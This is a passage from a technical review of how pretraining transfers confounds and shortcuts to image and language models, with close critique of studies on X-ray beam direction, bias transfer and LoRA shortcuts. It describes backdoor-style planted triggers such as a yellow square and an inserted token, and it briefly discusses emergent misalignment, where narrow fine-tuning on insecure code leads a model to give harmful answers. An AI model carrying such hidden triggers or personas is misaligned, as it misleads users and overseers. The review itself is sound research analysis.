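| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.088 |
| DenseNet-121 | Random | 0.710 | 0.567 | 0.142 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.783 | 0.599 | 0.184 |

There was no pretrained ResNet-50, so only the two DenseNets can be compared directly. With 1 − AUC as the error, G is −0.136, so pretraining helped a lot.

Some of that benefit may come from the training settings. All three networks used settings chosen for pretrained weights, and training stopped after three epochs without improvement. The randomly initialised DenseNet was already much worse at Stanford, which suggests that it needed different settings or more time. The training settings are less likely to explain the ResNet-50's result, because it nearly matched the pretrained DenseNet at Stanford but scored 0.104 lower on MIMIC-CXR. That difference is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.016 between runs of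 the pretrained network, though part of it could be due to the architecture.

Janizek and colleagues had good reason to worry that pretraining would make the confound worse. Before any training on X-rays, a DenseNet with ImageNet weights already represented the two beam directions quite differently. But a cue can be easy to detect without becoming a shortcut. Networks trained to identify the patient's sex from the X-ray were almost perfect, yet the pneumonia network's scores were unrelated to sex. Pneumonia was almost equally common in men and women, so sex did not help predict it.

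The pretrained network used beam direction to predict pneumonia. The team created training sets of 20,000 X-rays, half with each beam direction and 5% with pneumonia, and varied how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the two directions. They trained a new pneumonia network on each set. They also trained a small second network to guess the beam direction from the pneumonia score alone.

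| Ratio of pneumonia rates between the two directions | Pneumonia AUC on MIMIC-CXR | AUC for guessing the direction from the pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.496 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.624 | 0.756 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.575 | 0.944 |

As the confound grew stronger, the pneumonia score became a better predictor of beam direction and the network did worse at the other hospital. In another experiment on the full dataset, the team trained the pretrained network to make its pneumonia score uninformative about beam direction. Its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.747 at Stanford but rose from 0.703 to 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR. Reliance on beam direction therefore probably caused much of the original drop in AUC between Stanford and MIMIC-CXR.

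Janizek and colleagues conclude that networks trained from scratch exploit confounds too. That is very likely true, but those networks' larger losses on MIMIC-CXR don't prove it, because the team tested for this only in networks that started from ImageNet weights. X-rays from another hospital system can differ in many ways besides beam direction, such as scanners, image processing and patients. At Stanford, both beam directions occur with and without pneumonia, so a change in that relationship alone would be an in-support shift, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect little benefit from pretraining. Under their rule, the pretrained network's advantage would come from better handling of unfamiliar images. A simple check would be to predict beam direction from the randomly initialised networks' pneumonia scores. If those scores predicted it no better than the pretrained network's did,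 greater reliance on this confound would be an unlikely explanation for the larger losses.

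## What if the confound was in the pretraining data?

In most of the experiments so far, the confound was in the source data. With bias transfer, a network instead inherits its reliance on a cue from the pretraining data.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested for bias transfer by planting a cue in ImageNet. They call the pretraining data "source" and the fine-tuning data "target", whereas this report has so far used "source" for the fine-tuning data.

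### The yellow square

ImageNet has 118 classes of dog. The team added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs, left the labels alone and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and sets of aircraft, flowers and food, without adding squares. For comparison, they did the same with a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet. The method comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data that later changes the network's predictions.

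The measure of sensitivity is the *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = P(wrong answer with the square | right answer without it)

If a network classifies 9,000 test images correctly and misclassifies 1,800 of them once the square is added, the rate is 20%. Even a network never trained on images with the square can have a rate above zero, because the square may hide part of the object. The evidence for bias transfer is therefore the difference between the two pretrained networks' rates.

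With frozen features, the network that had seen squares on dogs was more sensitive to the squares on all the new tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the gap but did not close it. This fits the theory, since directions absent from the source data keep their initial weights.

The effect of full fine-tuning depends on the architecture, however. Salman and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several other standard networks. The bias again transferred with frozen features, but all of these networks seemed more robust than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning. Their main results all use ResNet-18, so they may overstate how much bias usually remains after full fine-tuning.

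The team also varied how many dog photographs had the square. More squares made the pretrained network more sensitive to them on ImageNet, but there was no clear trend after fine-tuning. Even a small share of altered photographs was enough for the bias to transfer. This may be because fine-tuning discards the old final layer, and with it much of the link between the square and "dog". The feature that responds to the square remains, and the network may need only a few examples to learn it. A pretrained network's sensitivity on its original task seems to be a poor guide to how much bias will transfer.

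Finally, they added squares to the source images at random, so that the square predicted nothing. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning, but some of it remained with frozen features, presumably because the new classifier had to use features that still responded to the square.

### People, fences and tennis balls

Ordinary image content can transfer in the same way. In one experiment, the team pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO, chosen so that people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, none with people in them. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether its pretrained features were frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned.

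Another experiment used the celebrity photographs in CelebA. In the pretraining set, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old faces were men. The team fine-tuned the network on 10,000 other faces, half young and half old, in three versions: only women, 80% women, and equal numbers of women and men. Sex was unrelated to age in every version. The network still relied more on sex than one pretrained on a balanced set, in all three versions and whether or not its features were frozen.

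The version with equal numbers is the most surprising, because it contains thousands of examples that contradict the old rule. Balancing had been enough to remove the yellow square's influence under full fine-tuning. Here, though, the pretraining task and the new task were the same, so the network may have started with few errors to learn from.

Salman and colleagues also looked for cues that nobody had planted. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chainlink fences, and an ordinary ImageNet network is more likely to predict these classes when a yellow circle or chain-like pattern covers part of a picture. CIFAR-10 has neither class. The team pasted the two cues onto CIFAR-10 test images and compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch.

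The pretrained networks' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, again with both frozen features and full fine-tuning, while those of the from-scratch networks stayed almost evenly spread. The team found the same contrast when they pasted hats onto CIFAR-10 images, and when they used the fence and tennis-ball cues on several other datasets, including ones of birds and of indoor and outdoor scenes.

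These results show how the network's answers are distributed across classes, not how accurate they are, but a large shift implies many errors. If 40% of a network's answers name a class that makes up 10% of the images, at least 30% of its answers are wrong. The negative transfer gap G is therefore probably positive on images with the pasted cue, at least where the shift is large.

That is a loss on one specific test, and the same network can be better on ordinary images. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, pretraining raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Suppose that a chain pattern costs the pretrained network 30 points and the from-scratch network nothing. If a share q of the target images has the pattern, then

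G = 30q − 1.3 percentage points

Pretraining would hurt overall only if the pattern appeared in more than about 4% of the images. A rarer pattern could still matter a great deal if the images containing it were important, for example if they all came from one customer's fenced yard.

### Overwriting the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, accept that networks inherit bias but argue that modest changes to the source data can correct it. To create a strongly biased starting point, they pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA. They also pretrained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings and eye bags.

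Their measure of bias is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. A value of −0.46 for eye bags means that, among people without eye bags, the network wrongly reported them 46 percentage points more often in men than in women.

The network pretrained on sex was more biased than the most biased control for 4 of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. Networks were more likely to inherit bias from pretraining when the source data also linked the attribute to sex, and when the attribute was harder to learn than sex.

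The difference shrank with more source data and disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. In the examples with fewer images, networks trained from scratch were less biased than the pretrained ones but also less accurate. With all of the roughly 130,000 images, both reached the same accuracy and bias. So choosing the starting weights meant trading accuracy against bias only when labelled data were scarce, which is when people most want to use pretraining.

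In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky then raised this share in the fine-tuning set but left it at 20% in the test set. They did this either by using different images, while keeping the total at 1,024, or by giving some of the existing images more weight. They started from MoCo, a network pretrained without labels.

| Women's share of people with eye bags in the source | AUC, different images | Bias, different images | AUC, reweighted images | Bias, reweighted images |
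|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Changing the data by 10 points thus removed about 40% of the bias with different images, and about a quarter with reweighting, with almost no loss of AUC. Results for chairs in MS-COCO were similar. With 5,000 images and a network pretrained on pictures of places, raising women's share from 20% to 40% reduced the bias from −0.024 to −0.002, while AUC stayed at 0.84.

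These numbers are good evidence that the source data can be corrected with little effort, but weaker evidence that an inherited bias can be. The source data linked eye bags to men, so much of the −0.46 may have come from fine-tuning. Sex still predicted eye bags in the test set, so it was not a source-only confound. A network that relied less on sex would be fairer but might lose some AUC for that reason alone. The experiment with increasing amounts of data is more relevant to inheritance, because it compares different pretraining on the same source data.

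They also studied objects that look different in different parts of the world. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4% on household photographs from the geographically varied Dollar Street collection, and one pretrained on a more varied dataset scored 13.1%. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street. Raising that share to 20%, or about 13 more Dollar Street images, increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. But an answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five, and five random guesses among the 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time, more often than any of these networks did. Unless the list of possible answers was longer than 15, these scores deserve little weight.

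Although their titles suggest less agreement, both studies find that reliance on a cue can survive fine-tuning, and that source data with enough counterexamples can remove or greatly reduce it when all layers can change. Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion mainly because they froze layers. That can't be the full explanation, since some bias also survived when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all layers.

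It probably also matters whether the source data contain the cue. Almost every face gives some indication of the person's sex, so a network can learn when that cue fails even from an unbalanced set of faces. It learns nothing about yellow squares from clean photographs of aircraft, so adding more of them would not directly correct the bias, whereas adding squares at random did.

The CelebA results seem to conflict. Salman and colleagues still found bias after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags. The studies differed in both task and tuning. Wang and Russakovsky searched over 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues list a single setting. Running both pretraining methods on the same age task would show which difference matters.

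### Losing a core feature

Pretraining can also do harm by making a network ignore something it later needs. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pasted small pictures of ten objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They pretrained networks on different versions of the data, froze the features and trained a new final layer to name the pasted object.

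To measure how much the object affected the features, they compared pairs of images that differed only in which object was pasted on. Sensitivity is the average distance between the features of such a pair, divided by the same average for random pairs of images. A value near zero means changing the object hardly affects the features.

| Pretraining images | Pretraining task | Accuracy at naming the pasted object | Sensitivity to the object |
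|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs | Classify the photograph | 56% | 0.21 |
| Photographs with pasted objects | Classify the photograph | 15% | 0.08 |
| Photographs with pasted objects | Name the object | 100% | 0.99 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network that had never seen the pasted objects did much better than one that had seen them when they were irrelevant, because classifying the photographs had trained the second network to ignore the objects.

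The last row is close to a from-scratch baseline, because that network learned the object task directly from random weights. With that row as the baseline, G is +44 points for the network pretrained on plain photographs and +85 points for the one that had learned to ignore the objects. Both figures apply only to frozen features.

This failure doesn't require a confound. The photograph doesn't predict the object in either the training or the test data, so the networks can't use it as a shortcut. They do badly because their features contain too little information about the core feature. Unlike reliance on a confound, this problem also shows up in an ordinary test.

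The remedies differ too. A network that relies on a confound needs training examples in which the confound predicts the wrong answer. If the network has instead lost a core feature, more training on the new task may be enough, provided all the layers can change. Speicher and colleagues did not test this on the pasted objects, but they did test it on networks pretrained to ignore the wrong kinds of image change, such as blur when the new task involved rotation. These networks still had a large disadvantage after full fine-tuning on 200 images, but it was smaller with 2,000.

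The two failures can combine. In the two-cue example, a model trained from scratch relied mostly on the pixel because it responded half as strongly to the object. If pretraining halved the response to the pixel, the two cues would contribute equally, and any further weakening would make the object dominate. Losing a core feature can therefore make a model rely on a confound if the source data contain one. This may also have happened to the grey pixel in Dead Pixel CIFAR.

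In another experiment, they varied how often the pasted object matched the photograph's class during pretraining. As the match became more reliable, the features kept more information about the object. The features stayed about equally useful for classifying photographs until the match was perfect, and then became less useful. A perfect confound in the pretraining data can thus lead the network to use the confound and also to learn less about the core feature.

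### Large vision models

Many people use large pretrained vision models with frozen features, the setting in which bias transferred most reliably in the smaller experiments. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined several such models by calculating which parts of two images made their features similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo in the corner. For pictures of fish, the features of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to people in the image rather than the fish.

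In the fish task, the confound was strong and the core feature was weak. New classifiers were tested on the original fish images and on a rebalanced set in which every image contained a person, so a person's presence no longer helped identify the fish. Accuracy was lower on the rebalanced set, falling from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR features and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins features. For trucks, adding a logo to every image lowered the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP features from 85.0% to 80.5%. The altered tests may also have been harder for other reasons, though a conventionally supervised network was generally more stable.

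CLIP's response to text may also affect medical models built from it. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free X-rays in one of its two data collections, and the similarity between COVID cases came largely from text printed on the images. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the research, attributes this reliance on text to CLIP. That is plausible, but medical images often contain text too, so PubMedCLIP could have learned or strengthened this reliance during its medical training.

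Some cues in frozen features are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 vision models and found that the features of some models trained on images and text could identify an image's JPEG compression level with more than 80% accuracy. This cue strongly helped nearest-neighbour classification when the labelled data linked it to the right class, and did serious harm only when they linked it to the wrong one. When the team assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

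Models for tissue images show that further training can remove such traces. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, grouped lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals by their features. They scored how well the groups matched the hospital and the presence of cancer, from 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. With the original Phikon-v2 model, the scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning on data from other hospitals, they were 0.01 and 0.67. This supports Wang and Russakovsky's view that inherited features can change a great deal, even in models pretrained on large datasets.

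An inherited bias is not necessarily larger than the one a network would learn from scratch. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet inherit some reliance on where things are in an image. But after fine-tuning, they relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch, and pretraining improved accuracy most on datasets where position mattered most.

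Bias is harder to trace in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that misleading visual cues could make such models more than ten times as likely to report an object that was not there. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found frequent reliance on misleading cues across 15 models and 124 types of cue. These tests don't show whether the reliance comes from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joined them.

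Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for the origin of the bias more directly. They took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias and connected each to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, on the same data each time. They then compared each CLIP model's bias with that of the combined model in 28 ways, such as differences in accuracy between images of men and women. No correlation was statistically significant.

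Their explanation is that training the connecting network makes the ten systems alike. The rise in average similarity between the systems' feature spaces, from 0.940 to 0.994, supports this. But with only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest they found was 0.61. The bias scores were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures containing guitars. Given these results, a strong and consistent link between CLIP's measured bias and the final system's bias is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

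## Does the same thing happen in language models?

Language models also learn shortcuts, but pretraining usually makes them rely less on confounds. In most language tasks, the label depends on grammar or meaning, while the confounds are surface cues, such as a particular word or the number of words two sentences share. Pretraining on enough text makes a network more likely to use grammar and meaning, which are the core features in these tasks. When the label is itself a surface property, as in Dead Pixel CIFAR, the same tendency should be harmful, but researchers have hardly studied such tasks.

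### Word overlap

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) directly compared pretrained and random weights in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained BERT, an early language model whose base version has 110 million parameters, on two tasks.

In the first task, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The source data are 393,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, in which the second sentence usually follows if it shares most of its words with the first. In the target dataset, HANS, this rule often fails. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists".

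The second task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The source dataset is 364,000 question pairs from Quora, in which questions with exactly the same words are nearly always paraphrases. In the target dataset, PAWS, such questions often differ in meaning, for instance because "smart" and "dumb" are swapped in a question about dogs.

| Network | MNLI (source) | HANS (target) | Quora (source) | PAWS (target) |
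|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but learned from ten times as much text. For BERT-base, the negative transfer gap G is −12.6 points on HANS and +4.5 points on PAWS.

The positive gap on PAWS is larger than the variation between runs, but it is weak evidence that the from-scratch network learned more about what the questions mean. Both networks scored below the 50% that guessing would give, and the from-scratch network may have come closer to 50% only because it had learned the word-overlap rule less thoroughly. PAWS also has only 677 pairs, so the 4.5-point gap amounts to about 30 pairs.

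The from-scratch network was probably also undertrained. It used the same low learning rate as the pretrained one, and ESIM, an older network without this kind of pretraining, reached 78.1% on MNLI. But ESIM scored only 49.1% on HANS, so better training on the source might not have helped on the target.

Tu and colleagues traced the benefit of pretraining to a few source examples that contradict the confound. In 727 MNLI pairs, or about 0.2%, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, yet the second doesn't follow. They removed counterexamples from the source, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained networks did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same amount at random did not have this effect.

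The pretrained networks also needed time to learn from the counterexamples. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. In the two-cue example, too, exceptions in the source corrected the model's preference only slowly.

The Quora data contain only 247 such counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from. Networks trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each target quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

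Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not help networks extrapolate but does help them learn from rare counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude almost the opposite for images. The two groups disagree partly because Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured whether pretraining helps beyond what source accuracy predicts, whereas BERT's pretraining raised accuracy on both the source and the target. The confound was also weaker in the spurious tint experiment, where half the images had a random tint, than in MNLI, where counterexamples are so rare that the shift is close to out-of-support. The starting weights can still matter under such a shift, and they seem to have favoured word overlap when most of the counterexamples were removed.

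### How much text does a preference for grammar take?

A network can represent a grammatical rule without using it. To distinguish the two, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical cue and a surface cue. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every sentence with label 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two cues. The team built 20 tasks like this by pairing each of four grammatical cues with each of five surface cues.

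They scored each network by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical cue, from −1 (it always follows the surface cue) to +1 (it always follows the grammar). They pretrained twelve networks on between 1 million and 1 billion words and also included the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a few counterexamples that supported the grammatical rule.

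| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the networks switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly switched without any |

Most of the networks could already recognise the grammatical cues. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on sentences where only one cue predicted the label, nearly all did well, except on two grammatical cues that took about 100 million words to learn. Learning to prefer grammatical cues took far more text than learning to recognise them.

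Even RoBERTa-base often followed the surface cue, though this depended on the cue. It usually relied on grammar rather than the word "the", but the networks strongly preferred title case (a capital letter on every word). Hardly any of them relied on sentence length.

### Predicting which cue a network will use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict a network's choice from how easily it could extract each cue, an idea close to availability. Their measure is the *minimum description length*, or MDL. Imagine sending someone the value of a cue for every sentence, one block at a time. The receiver trains a classifier on the blocks received so far, and the better it predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block costs:

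MDL = (bits for the first block) + Σ_i −log₂ P(values in block i | classifier trained on the earlier blocks)

A cue that the network learns from few examples has a low MDL. All the layers can change while the classifier trains, so MDL measures how easily the network learns the cue from its starting weights. The ratio MDL(confound) / MDL(core feature) is high when the core feature is easier to learn than the confound.

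The team tested this on 20 pairs of cues. The core feature was a grammatical rule, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the confound was usually a surface cue, such as the first word or the sentence's length. They started with 2,000 sentences in which the cues agreed, introduced counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the network classified almost perfectly.

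The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the confound, the fewer counterexamples the network needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model, and the weakest correlation among the five networks was −0.50. When the core feature was easier to extract than the confound, networks tended to use it without any counterexamples.

This correlation is less surprising given how Lovering and colleagues estimated the MDL of the core feature. They trained the network to separate sentences with both cues from sentences with only the confound, and learning from the counterexamples requires nearly the same distinction. They also acknowledge that they have not shown a causal effect; showing one would require changing how extractable a cue is before fine-tuning. Still, the pattern seems to extend beyond labelled examples to networks that learn from rewards,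 in which *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested for the same bias.

### When the label is a surface property

None of these three studies set out to test a surface label with a grammatical confound, but the Warstadt results show what would happen on that experiment's own tasks. Without counterexamples, the training sentences fit both rules, so they would be the same if the surface cue determined the label. Only the scoring of the test sentences would change. A network that gave the grammatical answer on 80% of them would be right on 20%, and its score would change from +0.6 to −0.6.

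On those terms, RoBERTa-base would have a higher target error than the networks pretrained on less text, as the Dead Pixel result would suggest. This comparison still doesn't measure G, because even the least trained network had read a million words, and a randomly initialised network might do better or worse than that one.

Larger models can have the same kind of preference when they learn from examples in a prompt, without a change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, a 2023 comparison of two GPT-3 models, used examples whose labels fitted two rules. Both models generally labelled sentences by sentiment instead of by length or the presence of a word such as "food", which helps only if the user meant sentiment. On pairs of sentences, the original model tended to follow word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions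 tended to follow meaning. Later training can therefore also change the preference.

### Harm hidden in an average

Pretraining can improve a network's average accuracy while making it worse on particular words. In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks to tag words in news articles, then fine-tuned them on social media posts. The tags marked parts of speech, phrases or names. They trained other networks only on the posts, although these also started with word vectors learned from a large amount of text.

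On every dataset, fine-tuned networks did better on average than networks trained from scratch. In a phrase-tagging task called TChunk, pretraining corrected about 4.7% of the tags but introduced errors in about 1.7% that the from-scratch network had got right, for a net gain of 3 points. Meftah and colleagues call these new errors "hidden negative transfer".

Many of the spoiled words had a capital letter. In news text, a capital inside a sentence reliably marks a proper noun, but people on social media use capitals more freely. The fine-tuned networks wrongly tagged words such as "Charity" and "Night" as proper nouns. One unit responded strongly to "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning, and to "Man" and "Father" during it. This looks like bias transfer, since the networks learned to rely on capitals from the pretraining data and still did so after training on posts that contradict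 that pattern.

The 1.7% probably overstates the harm, because some of the spoiled tags must be due to chance. Two networks trained from different random weights also make different mistakes, which is why averaging two of them raised accuracy on one part-of-speech dataset from 86.8% to 89.0%. The TChunk validation set is also small, and 1.7% of its 2,242 words is only about 38. The pattern in capitalised words is better evidence of harm than the count.

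Freezing the pretrained features revealed the hidden harm, as accuracy was lower than from scratch on all seven part-of-speech, phrase and word-form datasets. On Slovene posts, for example, accuracy was 70.2% with frozen features and 84.4% from scratch, so G was +14.2 points. Meftah and colleagues' method, PretRand, trains extra randomly initialised units alongside the pretrained ones. It reduced the share of spoiled tags by about 0.9 points on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

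### Large language models

Models hundreds of times larger than BERT still learn simple shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a single token, such as a date, into training texts of one class. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the token was in class 0 training texts, the model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 texts to class 0. When it was in class 1 training texts, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model had split them 14,003 to 10,997.

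This is the closest textual counterpart to the one-pixel experiments on CIFAR-10, and pretraining did not prevent the shortcut here either. The result does not necessarily contradict the finding that RoBERTa-base ignored the word "the", since an inserted date probably stands out more and RoBERTa-base did respond to some other surface cues.

Shortcuts do not always lower accuracy much. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted cue or restriction. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in some arithmetic tasks it was the same or higher. They had no version without either, so the comparison shows only the effect of raising the share from 10% to 90%.

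Some confounds in large models come from pretraining. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, a 2025 study of clinical notes, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on identifying patients' drug use. The model wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of cases where the notes reported drinking, compared with 29% where they reported no drinking. For smoking, the figures were 61% and 30%. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model made fewer of these errors, with rates of 32% and 12% for drinking and 36% and 7% for smoking. The gap for drinking shrank from 37 points to 20, but the gap for smoking hardly changed. Since the models also differ in size, fine-tuning may not account for all of the improvement.

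Abstract cues can be confounds too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. Grammar is the confound here, so a preference for grammar over surface cues does not protect the model.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a shortcut to a model's whole manner of writing. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning response on unrelated topics, such as healthcare and gun control, rose from 0.336 to 0.473. They give the same explanation for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful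 answers to unrelated questions. In their account, the code examples share a malicious persona, which the model learns along with the task. In an earlier experiment they cite, insecure code presented as teaching material did not have this effect.

A political slant or a persona is a property of the answers, not a cue that predicts a label, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of a source-only confound used for classifiers. But these cases suggest how pretraining could be necessary for the failure. A network trained only on 3,407 posts about finance could hardly express a consistent view on gun control.

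Researchers seldom train the same large architecture from random weights on the task, so G is usually unknown. When labels depend on meaning, pretraining almost certainly beats random initialisation, because a few thousand examples are far too few to learn a language from. Text pretraining may help even with tasks unrelated to language, as *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) found, but only for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

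Whether pretraining helps or hurts is much less certain when a surface feature determines the label. A textual Dead Pixel test could use reviews in which an inserted date determines the label. The date would always match the review's sentiment in the source, but not in the target. The token experiment suggests that a large pretrained model might do well. If all its test texts contained the token, the model predicted the label indicated by the token on about 98% or 99% of them, depending on the class, so even a perfect network trained from scratch could have beaten it by only about 2 percentage points. A less conspicuous cue, such as the word "the", would be a harder test.

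## What else makes pretraining lose to random initialisation, and how can the causes be told apart?

Pretraining can lose to random initialisation even when the source and target data come from the same distribution, in which case there can be no source-only confound. A negative transfer gap, G, greater than zero therefore does not by itself show that a confound is the cause. The pretrained features may not suit the task, or pretraining may have left the weights hard to train.

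### Features that don't suit the task

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, calculated exactly when unsuitable features make pretraining hurt, for networks whose units are all linear. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The correct output is β₁·x in the pretraining task and β₂·x in the new task, where β₁ and β₂ are lists of d weights, each of length 1. Three more quantities matter:

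- θ is the angle between β₁ and β₂, and cos²θ is the share of the new task's variation that β₁ can explain. Tahir and colleagues describe this share as the target function's power in the pretrained subspace.
- n is the number of labelled examples of the new task, and γ = n/d.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels.

With unlimited pretraining data and very small initial weights, the features of the pretrained network shrink to a single direction, β₁. If those features stay frozen, the new final layer can only rescale one number, so the error cannot fall below sin²θ, however many labelled examples there are. A network trained from scratch can learn any direction, but n examples determine only n of the d directions. Without label noise, its error is 1 − γ until n reaches d, and zero after that. For large n and d, with n below d, the gap is

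G = sin²θ − (1 − γ) = γ − cos²θ

Pretraining therefore hurts once γ, the amount of data for the new task, exceeds cos²θ, the new task's power in the pretrained subspace.

Suppose d = 500 and cos θ = 0.6. Then frozen features start to hurt at cos²θ × d = 0.36 × 500 = 180 examples. The table gives the share of variation that each network leaves unexplained.

| Labelled examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
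|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 180 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 450 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Full fine-tuning helps throughout this example. As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions that the examples do not determine. Those weights are near zero in the from-scratch network and match β₁ in the fine-tuned one. The squared distance from β₂ to zero is 1, and from β₂ to β₁ it is 2 − 2cos θ. The fine-tuned network's error is therefore (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ), and fine-tuning hurts only if cos θ is below 0.5. If cos θ were 0.3, the fine-tuned network's error at 100 examples would be 1.12, which is worse than always answering zero.

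Label noise creates an exception. With σ² = 0.04, the from-scratch error at 475 examples rises to 0.81, so frozen features help again. Noise greatly increases an unregularised model's error when it has about as many examples as weights. Pretraining wins between roughly 467 and 531 examples for that reason alone, and could do so even if β₁ had nothing in common with β₂. In simulations, adding weight decay to the from-scratch network removed this apparent benefit.

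Tahir and colleagues found a similar boundary in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They generated the new task's labels with a network of 100 units and left some of those units out of the pretraining task. The more units they left out, the less data a network trained from scratch needed to overtake frozen features. Their prediction of this crossover became more accurate as data grew.

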